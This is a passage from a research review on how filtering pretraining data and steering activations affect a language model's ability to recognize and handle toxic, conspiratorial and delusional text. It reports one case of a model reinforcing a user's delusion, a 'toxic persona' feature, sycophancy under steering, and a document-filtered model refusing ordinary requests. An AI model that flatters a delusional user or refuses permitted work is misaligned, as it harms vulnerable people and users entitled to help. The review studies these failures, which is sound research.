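The strictest filter raised the loss on toxic text by 0.90. This means that the filtered model gave the correct token, on geometric average, about 41% of the probability that the unfiltered model gave it (*e*^−0.90 ≈ 0.41). The mildest filter, which removed 15% of the documents, produced more than half of that increase and hardly changed the loss on harmless text.

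The small unfiltered model predicted harmless text slightly worse than the most heavily filtered large model did, but it predicted toxic text much better. General weakness therefore can't explain the large model's trouble with toxic text, which was specific to what the filter had removed.

A model that predicts abusive text badly might still recognize it. Welbl and colleagues tested this by training a linear probe to detect toxicity from a model's activations. The probe reached an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall, where 1 is perfect) of 0.78 on the unfiltered model and 0.73 on the most heavily filtered one. Filtering made toxicity slightly harder to detect from the activations, but most of the information remained.

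### The cost to particular groups

The filters also made the models worse at predicting text by and about certain groups of people. The model trained on unfiltered data had nearly the same loss on Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors (3.412 and 3.414), but filtering raised the loss more for the women. Of the ethnic groups tested, Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss before filtering and the largest increase after it. Loss was already higher on tweets in African-American English than on tweets in white-aligned English (5.53 against 4.77), and filtering widened the gap. Welbl and colleagues note that African-American English makes up only 0.07% of C4's documents even before these filters are applied.

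Perspective API tends to give high toxicity scores to text that merely mentions certain groups. Of the most heavily filtered model's outputs that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". Human raters judged most of the high-scoring output from heavily detoxified models to be harmless. Both this experiment and that of Longpre and colleagues also used Perspective API to select the training text. Some of the measured fall in toxic output may therefore come from models avoiding certain topics altogether.

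Other classifiers would harm different groups. Stranisci and colleagues audited sentences that at least one filter had flagged. Of those mentioning Central Americans, the list of sexual words had flagged 99.3%, while the Dolma classifier had flagged 8.1%. A filter for delusional text could make a model worse at understanding what people with psychosis write, including when they ask for help, but nobody seems to have measured this.

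### Whether the loss of recognition is real

Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that repeating their experiments was too expensive. However, they report scores for unfiltered C4 twice, once beside the toxicity filters and once beside the quality filters, which provides an accidental check on how much scores vary. The two sets differ by 1.9 points on Social Bias Frames and by 1.6 on one round of DynaHate, so a change of one or two points on a single test means very little. The averages over all four tests differ by only 0.1, which is more reassuring, although one pair of averages could agree by luck.

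The pattern across thresholds is stronger evidence. In both collections, average recognition falls at every step from no filter to the strictest. If filtering made no difference, the chance of six models falling in exactly that order would be 1 in 720 (6!), and it happened in both collections. Filtering almost certainly lowered recognition in these models, but it is unclear how large the effect would be in practice and whether the missing toxicity caused it.

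Fine-tuning probably makes the effect of filtering look smaller. Before its recognition test, each model trained for 10,000 steps on batches of 128 labelled examples, which could teach it much of what the filter had removed. A general-purpose assistant given the post about the white van may have had far less training of this kind. However, fine-tuning doesn't make up for every gap in pretraining. Longpre and colleagues also trained models on web pages from different years, and a model whose pages came from a different period than the test data still performed worse after fine-tuning on text from the test period.

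Lost data could also be part of the explanation. Every model trained for the same number of steps, but filtering reduced the variety of the text. Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023), in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, avoided this problem by replacing the 4.1% of text samples that scored above 0.5 with the same number of non-toxic samples. They then tested whether models could detect offensive, insulting or lewd text from 32 labelled examples in the prompt, with no fine-tuning.

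Their filtered models did better than unfiltered ones, by an average of 2.5% across models with 357 million and 1.3 billion parameters. The gain was 11.5% with 8.3 billion parameters. But when Prabhumoye and colleagues removed the most toxic 2.5% of documents without replacing them, a model with 357 million parameters became 8% worse at detection.

Lost data may not explain the whole drop in performance. A drop of 8% is suspiciously large for losing one document in forty, especially since the same model dropped only 1% on general language tests. Small models are often erratic when they have to learn a task from a prompt, so both the gain and the loss may be partly noise. The two filters also worked on different units, one on samples of 2,000 tokens and the other on whole documents. And a filter that removes 4% of the text leaves a model many more chances to learn about abuse than one that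 removes 39%.

Prabhumoye and colleagues suggest that their filtered models did well because models trained only on non-toxic sentences assign low probability to toxic ones. If so, this is a crude form of recognition. A filtered model might also assign low probability to delusional posts, but it might do the same with experimental poetry and bad translations. It would need more than this signal to respond well to the writer of a delusional post.

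Newer work suggests that the data lost to filtering could matter more as developers use more computing power. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models of 15 million to 7 billion parameters on samples of Common Crawl, with and without standard filters for language, repetition and quality. Small models did better when trained on filtered text. But in a comparison of five filters on a sample of 670 million tokens, models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the unfiltered sample if they trained for long enough. Large models could even benefit from extra web pages with their words shuffled, presumably because related words still appeared together.

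Mohri and colleagues measured how well models predict clean web text, educational pages and synthetic text, so their results don't directly measure toxicity or the ability to recognize conspiratorial text. They estimate that, for a collection of 240 trillion tokens, it might take about 10^30 arithmetic operations before training on unfiltered text works better than training on filtered text. They allow that false content could still do harm if it looks identical to high-quality text, a description that fits polished conspiratorial articles rather well, but they did not find large amounts of such content in Common Crawl.

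### The missing experiment on conspiratorial and delusional text

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that removes conspiratorial or delusional text from pretraining data and then tests whether the model can recognize such text. Nobody seems to have repeated the toxicity experiments on models near the size of current ones, either. The largest model in the experiments above had 8.3 billion parameters, about a sixtieth of Beam's 501 billion.

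Recent experiments on training data address related questions. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* reports the effects of adding posts from the forum 4chan, and Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical knowledge. *Layer of Truth*, a 2025 study, is closer in subject because it trains existing models on false statements and tracks how their preference for the true version changes. But those models had already been trained on web text, and the study adds false facts rather than conspiratorial arguments.

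Results for one kind of text may not hold for another. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) raises the question of why filtering seems to remove scientific knowledge durably but fails to protect against toxicity. Conspiratorial text involves both knowledge and a style of reasoning. A model needs facts to repeat the established theories about Princess Diana, but it can invent a new one about the gas company using only the style. Filtering might therefore work better against famous theories than against new ones.

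Researchers who study delusions and conspiracy theories have mostly tested finished models. *DelusionEval* (2026) reviews six earlier evaluations of how chatbots handle delusions, all of which used existing models or chatbots. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) calls for work on both pretraining and post-training to teach models to recognize and counter delusional narratives without being confrontational. Bates and colleagues note that the pretraining data of the models they tested probably included similar conspiracy narratives. Their results therefore can't show how a model trained without such narratives would perform.

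The closest experiment dates from 2021. In *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, Helen Ngo, Cooper Raterink and colleagues at the company Cohere tried to filter text by the views it expresses, with or without insults. They wrote "trigger phrases" that summed up the rhetoric they wanted to remove, such as "Antifa is anti-American" and "Social justice warriors hate the white race." Then they took the opening of each document *d*, appended each phrase *t*, and had a model trained on unfiltered text calculate how likely the phrase was as a continuation:

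score(*d*) = the highest value of log *p*(*t* | *d*) over all phrases *t*

A document scores high if the phrase would be a likely continuation of its text. Ngo and colleagues removed the 3.7% of documents that scored above −4. Perspective API would have missed most of those documents, which supports the suspicion that a toxicity filter lets calmly worded claims through.

The removed pages included a tweet from November 2020 in which Donald Trump claimed to have easily won the presidential election and called votes counted without observers illegal. They also included a website's rules for reader comments and a post comparing religious morals to food from the trash. Reviewers judged 9.4% of the high-scoring documents they checked to be harmful, a category that included propaganda and misinformation, compared with 0.7% of lower-scoring documents. Another 5.9% of the high-scoring documents explained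 or opposed harmful views, and 83% fell into neither group.

Models trained on the filtered text produced less toxic output. Their maximum toxicity score was 0.78, compared with 0.93 for models trained on unfiltered text and 0.88 for models trained on text filtered only with a list of banned words. Ngo and colleagues did not test whether the models made fewer claims about stolen elections or could still recognize such claims made by others.

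A developer could adapt this method by writing trigger phrases for conspiratorial text, perhaps "That is exactly what they want you to believe." Ngo and colleagues warn that the method may miss rare kinds of text, which probably include most private delusions. It also requires a model that has read the unwanted text. They tried to save money by scoring documents with models of 128 million and 355 million parameters, but these could not reliably find text related to the phrases, so they had to use a model of 1.5 billion parameters whose training data included all the text they hoped to remove.

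## Experiments that add 4chan posts and steer the model afterwards

Instead of filtering, a developer could train a model on extra toxic text and suppress the toxicity later. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, by Kenneth Li and three colleagues at Harvard, reports the main test of this idea. Models trained on some 4chan posts wrote more toxic text than a model trained on clean data, but they wrote less than the clean model when both were steered the same way. 4chan helped launch several conspiracy theories, but the researchers measured only toxicity.

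### The models and the forum

The Harvard researchers trained copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with about one billion parameters, on the same clean text from C4 plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board. They raised the posts' share from 0% to 25% in steps of five points, which increased the total from 20.1 billion to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained two models on each mixture, with different random seeds. Because the clean text stayed constant, no model lost useful data the way filtered models do, but the models with more 4chan posts also trained on more text overall.

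4chan is an anonymous forum that deletes its threads within days. The posts came from an archive of 134.5 million posts, described in *Raiders of the Lost Kek*, that Papasavva, Zannettou and colleagues (2020) collected from one of the forum's boards between 2016 and 2019. News outlets have named 4chan as the origin of the claim that "cheese pizza" was a pedophile code in Hillary Clinton's leaked emails. That claim contributed to Pizzagate, the theory behind a shooting at a Washington pizzeria. QAnon began on the same board in October 2017, when a user called "Q" claimed to be a government insider with secret knowledge of a war between Donald Trump and the "deep state".

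The OLMo models with added 4chan posts must therefore have been trained on a good deal of conspiratorial text. Nobody counted how much or tested whether the models repeated or recognized it.

Toxicity scores are a poor substitute for such a test. Only 37% of the board's posts score above 0.5 on Perspective API, though the Harvard researchers treat it as almost completely toxic. In *Is it a Qoincidence?*, Papasavva, Blackburn and colleagues (2020) studied a QAnon forum on Voat, a site similar to Reddit. They found that 23.3% of its posts scored above 0.5, compared with 39.9% in four general Voat forums.

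Before any steering, the models became steadily better at labelling toxic text as the share of 4chan posts rose, which agrees with the filtering results of Longpre and colleagues. The extra posts did little harm to general knowledge. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, models trained on equal amounts of text scored 31.2% with no 4chan posts, 32.8% with 20% and 31.4% with 25%. Guessing gives 25%, so all of these scores are only modestly above chance.

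### Why toxic text might make toxicity easier to suppress

The proposed explanation is about how a model stores *features*, which are properties of text such as "is in French" or "is insulting". Many features seem to correspond to directions in the model's activation space. A model usually has more features than dimensions, so the directions cannot all be perpendicular, and changing one feature also changes others.

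The researchers measure this overlap with *entanglement*. If *v_i* is the direction of feature *i*, scaled to length 1, then

entanglement of feature *i* = the largest value of |*v_i* · *v_j*| over all other features *j*

The product *v_i* · *v_j* is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. Entanglement is 0 if a feature is perpendicular to every other feature, and 1 if it lies on the same line as another feature. The formula uses absolute values because opposite directions interfere too. For example, if "rude" and "polite" pointed in opposite directions, pushing a model away from "rude" would push it towards "polite".

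Suppose a developer shifts a model's activations by 10 units along the toxicity direction. If that direction has a cosine of 0.8 with the direction for informal speech, the activations also move 8 units along the informal speech direction. With a cosine of 0.2, they move only 2 units.

Some entanglement is unavoidable. For *N* features in *M* dimensions, where *N* is larger than *M*, the highest entanglement must be at least

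√((*N* − *M*) / ((*N* − 1)*M*))

For three features in a plane, for example, the minimum is √(1/4) = 0.5, reached when their lines are 60 degrees apart. If two of the lines move closer together, those two features become more entangled, and the third can become less so. A model could therefore give one feature an unusually clear direction by placing others closer together.

To test whether more data gives a feature a clearer direction, the researchers trained a tiny model with four layers and four dimensions. Its training text came from three artificial sources, each producing sequences of four symbols by its own rules. This made 12 features (three sources times four sequences), for which the formula gives a minimum of 0.43. The researchers made one source rarer than the others by varying amounts and trained the model ten times on each mixture.

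When the source was very rare, its features were much more entangled than the other features. As its share grew, their entanglement fell sharply towards the average of the other features, which was about 0.8. The researchers suggest that toxicity in a model trained on C4 resembles the rare source. Toxicity's direction may overlap with those of more common ideas, in which case steering strongly against toxicity would damage them too.

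The researchers did not measure entanglement in the OLMo models. That would require a list of all the features in a real language model, and nobody has one. The experiment on the tiny model makes the explanation plausible, but the evidence from OLMo is indirect.

### Toxicity inside the OLMo models

That evidence comes from linear probes. OLMo-1B has 384 *attention heads*, small components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The researchers ran 8,960 texts from Toxigen through two models, one trained without 4chan posts and one with 25%. For each head, they trained a probe on four-fifths of the texts to classify them as toxic or harmless, then tested it on the rest.

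The probes were more accurate on average in the model trained with 4chan posts (p = 0.0002). The average gain was small (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18, apparently in percentage points), but more heads reached high accuracy, and steering uses only the best heads. The p-value overstates the strength of the evidence because heads in one model are not independent. It also doesn't measure how much the result would vary across many more pairs of trained models.

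The researchers also looked up the 50 tokens closest to each model's toxicity direction. They counted about 6 toxic tokens for the clean model and 11 for the model trained with 4chan posts. Both lists also contain many unrelated tokens, such as fragments of foreign words, so neither direction isolated toxicity very well.

### Steering, step by step

*Activation steering* shifts a model's activations along a chosen direction while it writes, to strengthen or weaken a trait. The Harvard researchers used a version called inference-time intervention, which Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, had developed to make models more truthful. It works as follows:

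1. Collect texts with and without the trait, and record the output of every attention head on each one.
2. Fit a probe to each head and rank the heads by how accurately their probes classify new texts.
3. Choose the best heads, here 30 of the 384. For each one, find a direction *θ* that separates the two kinds of text, and the standard deviation *σ* of the head's activations along it.
4. As the model writes each token, add *α* × *σ* × *θ* to the output of each chosen head. The number *α* sets the strength.

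Leaving most heads unchanged limits the side effects. The shift is a constant, so it adds almost no computation. In the 2023 experiments, the direction from the average false answer to the average true one worked better as *θ* than the probe's weights.

The developer can find a useful steering direction only if at least one attention head separates toxic from harmless text. If filtering before training makes that separation worse, it may also make later steering less precise.

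### Results after steering

The researchers gave each model 3,000 prompts from Toxigen and 3,000 from Real Toxicity Prompts, a set of unfinished sentences that tend to draw toxic continuations. They scored the outputs with Perspective API, here on a scale from 0 to 100. Steering can damage a model's general language ability, so they also measured each model's loss on ordinary web text. Weak, medium and strong steering mean *α* = 4, 8 and 12.

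| Training data | Treatment | Toxigen | Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Prompting | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 |
| Clean | Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| Clean | Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Prompting | 29.1 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
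| 10% 4chan | Weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Matching the models by loss is fairer than steering them at equal strength, because the same strength can damage one model more than the other. The clean model with medium steering scored 28.3 on Toxigen at a loss of 2.72. The 4chan model with weak steering scored 16.3 at a loss of 2.65, so it was less toxic and also predicted ordinary text better.

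The advantage was much smaller on Real Toxicity Prompts. The same two models scored 20.4 and 20.1, and the 4chan model's only real gain was its lower loss. At higher steering strengths, even that gain nearly disappeared, with the clean model scoring 13.3 at a loss of 2.88 and the 4chan model 14.3 at 2.85. One possible reason is that steering worked best on prompts like the Toxigen texts used to train the probes. A developer who wanted to suppress conspiratorial claims would face the same risk, because steering built from well-known theories might do little against new ones.

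The researchers also tried a simpler method, prompting the models to be respectful and to avoid toxic content, stereotypes and misinformation. This reduced the 4chan model's Toxigen score from 49.5 to 29.1, slightly below the clean model's 32.1 with the same instruction. The 4chan model also scored lower on Real Toxicity Prompts, where the instruction had almost no effect on the clean model.

The researchers then tried two common kinds of post-training. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on example answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely.

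| Share of 4chan posts | Toxigen after fine-tuning | Toxigen after DPO | Real Toxicity Prompts after fine-tuning | Real Toxicity Prompts after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.3 | 38.9 | 28.0 | 29.7 |
| 5% | 38.4 | 33.9 | 26.2 | 19.9 |
| 10% | 37.6 | 27.5 | 25.8 | 13.0 |
| 15% | 37.5 | 26.9 | 25.8 | 13.2 |
| 20% | 38.2 | 29.3 | 26.4 | 16.0 |

Adding 4chan posts hardly helped fine-tuning reduce toxicity, perhaps because the example answers covered general instructions, mathematics and code rather than civility. It helped DPO a lot. The model with 10% 4chan posts then scored 13.0 on Real Toxicity Prompts, compared with 29.7 for the clean model, and its loss was only 0.02 higher. This matters more in practice than the steering result because developers commonly use preference training such as DPO on their assistants.

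With steering, toxicity fell as the share of 4chan posts in the training text grew to 10%, then rose at higher shares, though it stayed below the clean model's level. After DPO, the best share was 10% or 15%, depending on the test. The researchers advise developers to find the right amount by experiment and call 25% exaggerated. The experiment on the tiny model doesn't explain the rise in toxicity above 10%, since entanglement there fell as the rare source became more common.

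### Quantity, share and other explanations

Ten percent would be a very large share of a modern collection, but in this experiment it was only about 2 billion tokens. That equals roughly 0.03% of the 6.7 trillion tokens of English web text that Reflection AI kept for Beam. If the effect depends on the amount of toxic text rather than its share, large web collections may already contain enough to produce it, and perhaps enough conspiratorial text too.

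Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, give some support to the idea that quantity matters. They tested whether a simple linear calculation could reproduce how a model gets from one name to another in a fact that links them, such as a country and its largest city. This usually worked once the pairs of names had appeared together often enough in training. The threshold was about 1,000 times on average for a version of OLMo with 7 billion parameters and 4,000 times for one with 1 billion, and it was similar early and late in training. With only three models, they could not be sure that larger models need fewer examples.

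A strict filter could easily leave enough mentions of QAnon and the "deep state" to meet a threshold of a few thousand, since newspapers write about both. Habits of reasoning are harder to count, because someone can treat counter-evidence as part of the plot without using any particular words. Merullo and colleagues studied only factual relations, so we can infer little from their thresholds about how many examples of such reasoning a model needs.

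Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, that steering works better when a model's activations clearly separate examples with the trait from examples without it. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern across several model families, but it also cites earlier evidence that success often depends more on the examples used to find the steering direction than on the model. A developer might therefore gain more from better examples than from changing the pretraining data.

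The 4chan experiment also lacks a control that would isolate the effect of toxicity. 4chan posts are short, informal and conversational, while C4 consists of web pages. Adding the same number of posts from a friendly gardening forum might also have improved steering somewhat. Without that comparison, it is uncertain how much of the benefit came from the posts' toxicity rather than their conversational style.

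*Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) independently supports the broader claim that pretraining affects how well post-training works. For the last 500 million tokens of pretraining, some models trained on safety-related text and others on ordinary web text. After identical post-training, the first group lost less of its tendency to refuse harmful requests. On one test, its erosion score was 35.7, compared with 51.2 for the second group. Because the first group's text was about safety, this result doesn't support training on abuse or conspiracy theories.

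### A direction for conspiracy talk

Steering against toxicity might also reduce some false claims. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a "toxic persona" feature. When the researchers strengthened it, the model assigned higher probability to incorrect advice and, in almost all cases, lower probability to correct advice. This suggests that toxicity and bad advice share some internal mechanisms. But a calm conspiracy theorist may sound nothing like a toxic persona, so a developer would probably want a separate steering direction for conspiratorial text.

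In *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions*, Soo, Chen and colleagues (2025) made a steering direction for conspiratorial text in Google's Gemma-2-9B. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a long list of features, most of which are zero for any given text. Many of these features have fairly clear meanings. They compared the features active in ten conspiratorial sentences with those active in ten others, kept the features that differed most, and calculated a direction that would activate them.

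The researchers used the direction to make the model *more* conspiratorial. Given the opening "I think", the steered model wrote that the FBI had captured a "Super-Being" from an alien craft, and that extraterrestrials were manipulating people through the Vatican. Another model scored each continuation for conspiratorial language and for coherence, and the researchers multiplied the two scores. Their method scored 0.413, while a simpler method, which subtracts the average activations of one set of sentences from those of the other, scored 0.420.

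The two directions produced conspiracy talk about equally well, but their cosine similarity was only 0.23, so Gemma evidently has no single direction for such talk. A developer who suppressed one direction might leave another intact. Soo and colleagues also found, in tests on other traits, that steering a model away from features tended to work less well than steering it towards them.

### Endorsing a theory and discussing it

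The effect of a steering direction depends heavily on the examples used to build it. Soo and colleagues used two sets of sentences that differed in subject as well as stance. The conspiratorial set included "The deep state" and "Connect the dots." Of the ten contrasting sentences, three were about fact-checking, transparency and peer review, and the rest were small talk about things like the weather and a phone battery.

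The strongest resulting feature responds to references to government, intelligence agencies and organized crime, and another responds to the word "the". Suppressing the strongest feature could make a model reluctant to discuss Watergate, and might not stop it from endorsing a conspiracy theory about vaccines. The scoring has a similar weakness. The judge looked for language that "suggests a conspiracy theory or belief", so it might well count an article that quotes a theory to refute it.

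*AutoLexSteer* (2026) describes the general problem. Two sets of examples often differ in length, syntax or format, so the direction may capture one of these differences instead of the intended concept. A better set of contrasts for conspiratorial text would keep the topic constant, as in this invented pair:

> The gas company is lying for whoever runs the vans.

> He thinks the gas company is lying for whoever runs the vans, but the company posted its repair schedule last week.

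Even this pair differs in length, and only the second sentence reports someone else's belief. A developer would need many pairs with varied wording, including third-person endorsements and first-person doubts. The developer could then steer the model and check whether it had stopped endorsing the theories but could still explain them accurately and recognize them in other people's posts. No published study appears to have run this test.

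*Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) examines conspiratorial reasoning more directly. In its conspiracy belief task, people and models read about pairs of events and rate the strength of their connection from 1 to 7. The study also uses sparse autoencoders to analyze the models' activations. A direction based on seeing connections between unrelated events could apply to the dead streetlight and the dead phone in the white van post, even though the post mentions no famous theory.

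Another option is to steer towards truth. The 2023 experiments used TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions that has a category on conspiracies. Steering raised the combined score for truth and informativeness of Alpaca, a small assistant model, from 32.5% to 65.1%. Truthfulness rose in most categories, with no clear pattern in which rose most. A truthful model can still describe a false theory, so this approach may preserve discussion better than suppressing the topic. But stronger steering made the models answer "I have no comment" more often, which would be a poor reply to a frightened person.

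### Steering away from reinforcing a delusion

A developer worried about delusional users needs to change how the model answers, no matter who brings up the belief. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tried to keep models in their usual helpful character. They recorded the activations of three models answering questions as themselves and in 275 roles, such as ghost, prophet and consultant. The "Assistant Axis" is the direction from the average role to the model's default character. Models stayed near the Assistant end when users asked for help with code or writing, but drifted away in therapy-like conversations and discussions of whether AI is conscious.

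Lu and colleagues then set a minimum for the model's position on this axis:

*h* ← *h* − *v* × min(*h*·*v* − *τ*, 0)

Here *h* is the activation vector, *v* the axis (scaled to length 1) and *τ* the minimum. If *τ* is 5 and the model's position *h*·*v* is 7, nothing changes. If the position drops to 2, the formula adds 3 units of *v* to bring it back to 5. Unlike ordinary steering, this does not alter the activations while the model behaves normally. The method cut harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts designed to give the model a bad character, without lowering performance on four tests of general ability.

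In one conversation, a user became convinced they had discovered a new kind of mind in Qwen 3 32B, an open model from Alibaba. When the user mentioned that relatives were worried, the unsteered model answered, "You're touching the edges of something real". When Lu and colleagues replayed the same user messages with the minimum in place, the model discussed AI consciousness more cautiously, did not reinforce the delusion, and encouraged healthier behavior.

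This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single conversation. Lu and colleagues also checked their chosen setting against their case studies before reporting it, so the case isn't an independent test. A real user would have reacted to the changed replies, perhaps by arguing harder or leaving. The delusion was also about the model itself, so staying in character may have helped more than it would with a delusional fear of something else, such as the gas company.

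The experiment also gives a reason to be careful with filters. When Lu and colleagues steered two base models towards the Assistant end, the models more often completed "My job is to" with the work of therapists, consultants and other helpers. The assistant's character seems to draw partly on people in the pretraining text. Filtering out delusional posts could also remove kind replies to them, which are part of that material, though a web collection probably includes many other helpful people.

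Steering can also replace one kind of bad reply with another. In *Beacon* (2025), steering a smaller Qwen model against flattery and agreement raised its accuracy from 67% to 76% on a very small test. Emotional agreement then made up a smaller share of the failures, but the share from hedged agreement rose from 27% to 64%. A hedged reply such as "you may be onto something" could still encourage a delusional user. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found that suppressing positive emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 made it less agreeable but also harsher.

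Conditional steering might avoid some of this by acting only when an internal signal crosses a threshold. *ALTSTEER* (2026) uses it to replace flat refusals with constructive alternatives. Prompting can have a similar effect. In *AI Psychosis* (2026), delusion-related language increased over long conversations, but giving the model a score for such language at each turn reduced or reversed the increase. Both methods depend on detecting the problem first. With a prompt, the score can come from a separate classifier. Conditional steering usually relies on the model's own activations, so if filtering made the model worse at recognizing delusional text, the steering could also start too late.

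## Experiments that remove a field of knowledge

The best evidence that a filtered model can still recognize the kind of text removed from its training data comes from Rathi and Radford, who filtered medical text out of pretraining data. The resulting models knew very little medicine but could still tell medical text from other text. One kind of filter made it easier to teach a model to refuse medical questions. Their explanation depends on vocabulary, though, so it probably applies better to conspiracy jargon than to suspicion expressed in plain words.

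### Filtering by document and by token

Rathi and Radford were interested in dangerous knowledge, such as how to make biological weapons, but their models were too small to show much of it. They instead tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology, a neighboring subject. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and compared three filters with no filter.

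The document filter dropped whole pages, while the two token filters kept every page and acted only on the medical tokens. With *loss masking*, the model reads those tokens but never learns to predict them, because training ignores its errors on them. *Token removal* replaces the tokens with a placeholder, so the model never reads them. The table applies each filter to an invented sentence from an article about farming.

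| Filter | What the model reads | What it learns to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Document filter, page kept | Nobody caught salmonella from the lettuce | Every word |
| Document filter, page dropped | Nothing | Nothing |
| Loss masking | Nobody caught salmonella from the lettuce | Every word except "salmonella" |
| Token removal | Nobody caught ____ from the lettuce | Every word except "salmonella" |

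Passing mentions like this are common. Only about 23% of the pages contained no medical tokens. The document classifier flagged 18% of pages as medical, but only half of the tokens on those pages were medical. A document filter therefore discards a lot of non-medical text and still leaves many medical tokens in the training data.

A model can learn from even short fragments of text. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that learned basic French from scraps of it in English pages. Conspiratorial claims quoted in news articles are similar fragments.

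Rathi and Radford found the medical tokens by labelling a sample of text with a sparse autoencoder's medical features, then training a small classifier on those labels. When they flipped some of the classifier's labels at random, even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A classifier for conspiratorial text would probably make more errors than one for medicine, since even GPT-4o missed many toxic ideological pages in the audit by Mendu and colleagues.

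### How much medicine the models lost

Rathi and Radford compared the computing power used to train a filtered model with the amount an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. Their largest model used more than 7,000 times as much with token removal, and about 30 times as much with the document filter.

Computing power in these experiments grows roughly with the square of a model's size, so these figures correspond to smaller differences in model size. After token removal, the model with 1.8 billion parameters performed on medical text like an unfiltered model with about 20 million. After document filtering, it performed like one with about 330 million. Both effects grew with model size. Filtering that began 40% of the way through training was about ten times less effective than filtering from the start.

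The filtered models did about as well as guessing on questions from Indian and US medical exams. Their scores in other subjects did not fall noticeably, apart from a slight drop in biology after token filtering. On commonly searched health questions, models trained with token filtering gave correct answers 10 to 20 times less often than the unfiltered model.

Rathi and Radford print answers to five of these health questions, and no filtered model answered that it didn't know. Asked how adults get botulism, the model trained with loss masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. Asked how to tell a cold from Covid, all three filtered models wrote about low temperatures, presumably because they had learned the word "cold" from pages about weather.

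Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, repeated part of this work with models of up to about one billion parameters. They measured how much worse each filter made a model at predicting the correct answers to test questions, where higher numbers mean more damage. These are the results for their largest models:

| Filter | Medicine | Biology | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filter | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.03 |
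| Token removal | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.12 |

Token removal did more than twice as much damage to medicine, but also to biology, so it was a stronger filter here but not a more selective one. Rathi and Radford found token filtering more selective in a fairer comparison, between filters that did equal damage to medicine. Even so, a token filter for conspiratorial text could make a model worse at neighboring subjects, such as investigative journalism or the history of espionage.

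### Recognizing medical text and refusing medical questions

Rathi and Radford tested recognition by fitting linear probes to label each token as medical or not. The probes were slightly less accurate on the filtered models than on the unfiltered one, and the gap shrank as the models grew.

Rathi and Radford then used probes to distinguish text about neurology from text about infectious disease, both of which the filters had targeted. Probes on the models trained with token filtering did much worse at this than probes on the unfiltered or document-filtered models, although they could tell each subject from non-medical text about as well. The token-filtered models still represented whether a text was medical but had largely lost the distinctions within medicine. Rathi and Radford ran this test only on their models with 61 million parameters, so larger models might do better.

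A similar loss could matter for conspiratorial and delusional text. A model that could flag both kinds as unusual but could not tell them apart might debate evidence with a delusional person who needed medical help.

Rathi and Radford also tested whether they could control how the models responded to medical questions. They took the largest models, which they had already trained to chat, and trained them further to refuse health questions in one sentence and answer ordinary requests normally. They repeated this training three times with different random seeds and tested the models on new questions.

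The model trained with token removal refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without refusing notably more ordinary requests. The model trained with loss masking refused slightly fewer medical questions than the unfiltered one. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

This last result is a concern because most developers filter by document. A probe could separate medical from other tokens in the document-filtered model's activations, so the model evidently had the information it needed, but refusal training did not teach it to use that information properly. One possible reason is that this model falls between the other two. The unfiltered model has learned what medicine is, and medical words are unfamiliar to the token-removal model, but the document-filtered model has encountered many medical words in passing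 without learning much about them.

The problem may also depend on how the model is trained to refuse. When Rathi and Radford trained the models to produce a single special marker instead of a written refusal, the document-filtered model refused few ordinary requests and did only slightly worse than the unfiltered model on medical ones.

Refusing is a much simpler skill than responding appropriately. A model that had learned only to refuse would not help the person who wrote the white van post. Rathi and Radford also chose to leave text about psychiatry, mental illness and psychology in the training data. Their models could still learn from what clinicians write about delusions, so the experiment doesn't show how well a model would perform without it.

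### Unfamiliar words and familiar words in unfamiliar uses

Surprisingly, a model with less medical knowledge refuses medical questions more reliably after refusal training. Rathi and Radford suggest this is because a filtered model only has to distinguish tokens it has trained on from tokens it has not. A word like "thrombus" would be unfamiliar to a model trained with token removal, and refusing when the words are unfamiliar is an easy rule to learn.

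Toxic text is different because it consists mostly of ordinary words. Training data without insults still contains "vermin" in articles about pest control and "go back" in travel directions, so these words are not new to the model. This could explain why Longpre and colleagues found that filtering reduced recognition of toxic text, and why Li and colleagues found that adding 4chan posts improved it. It also fits the neurology test, since terms from both subjects would be equally unfamiliar to the model.

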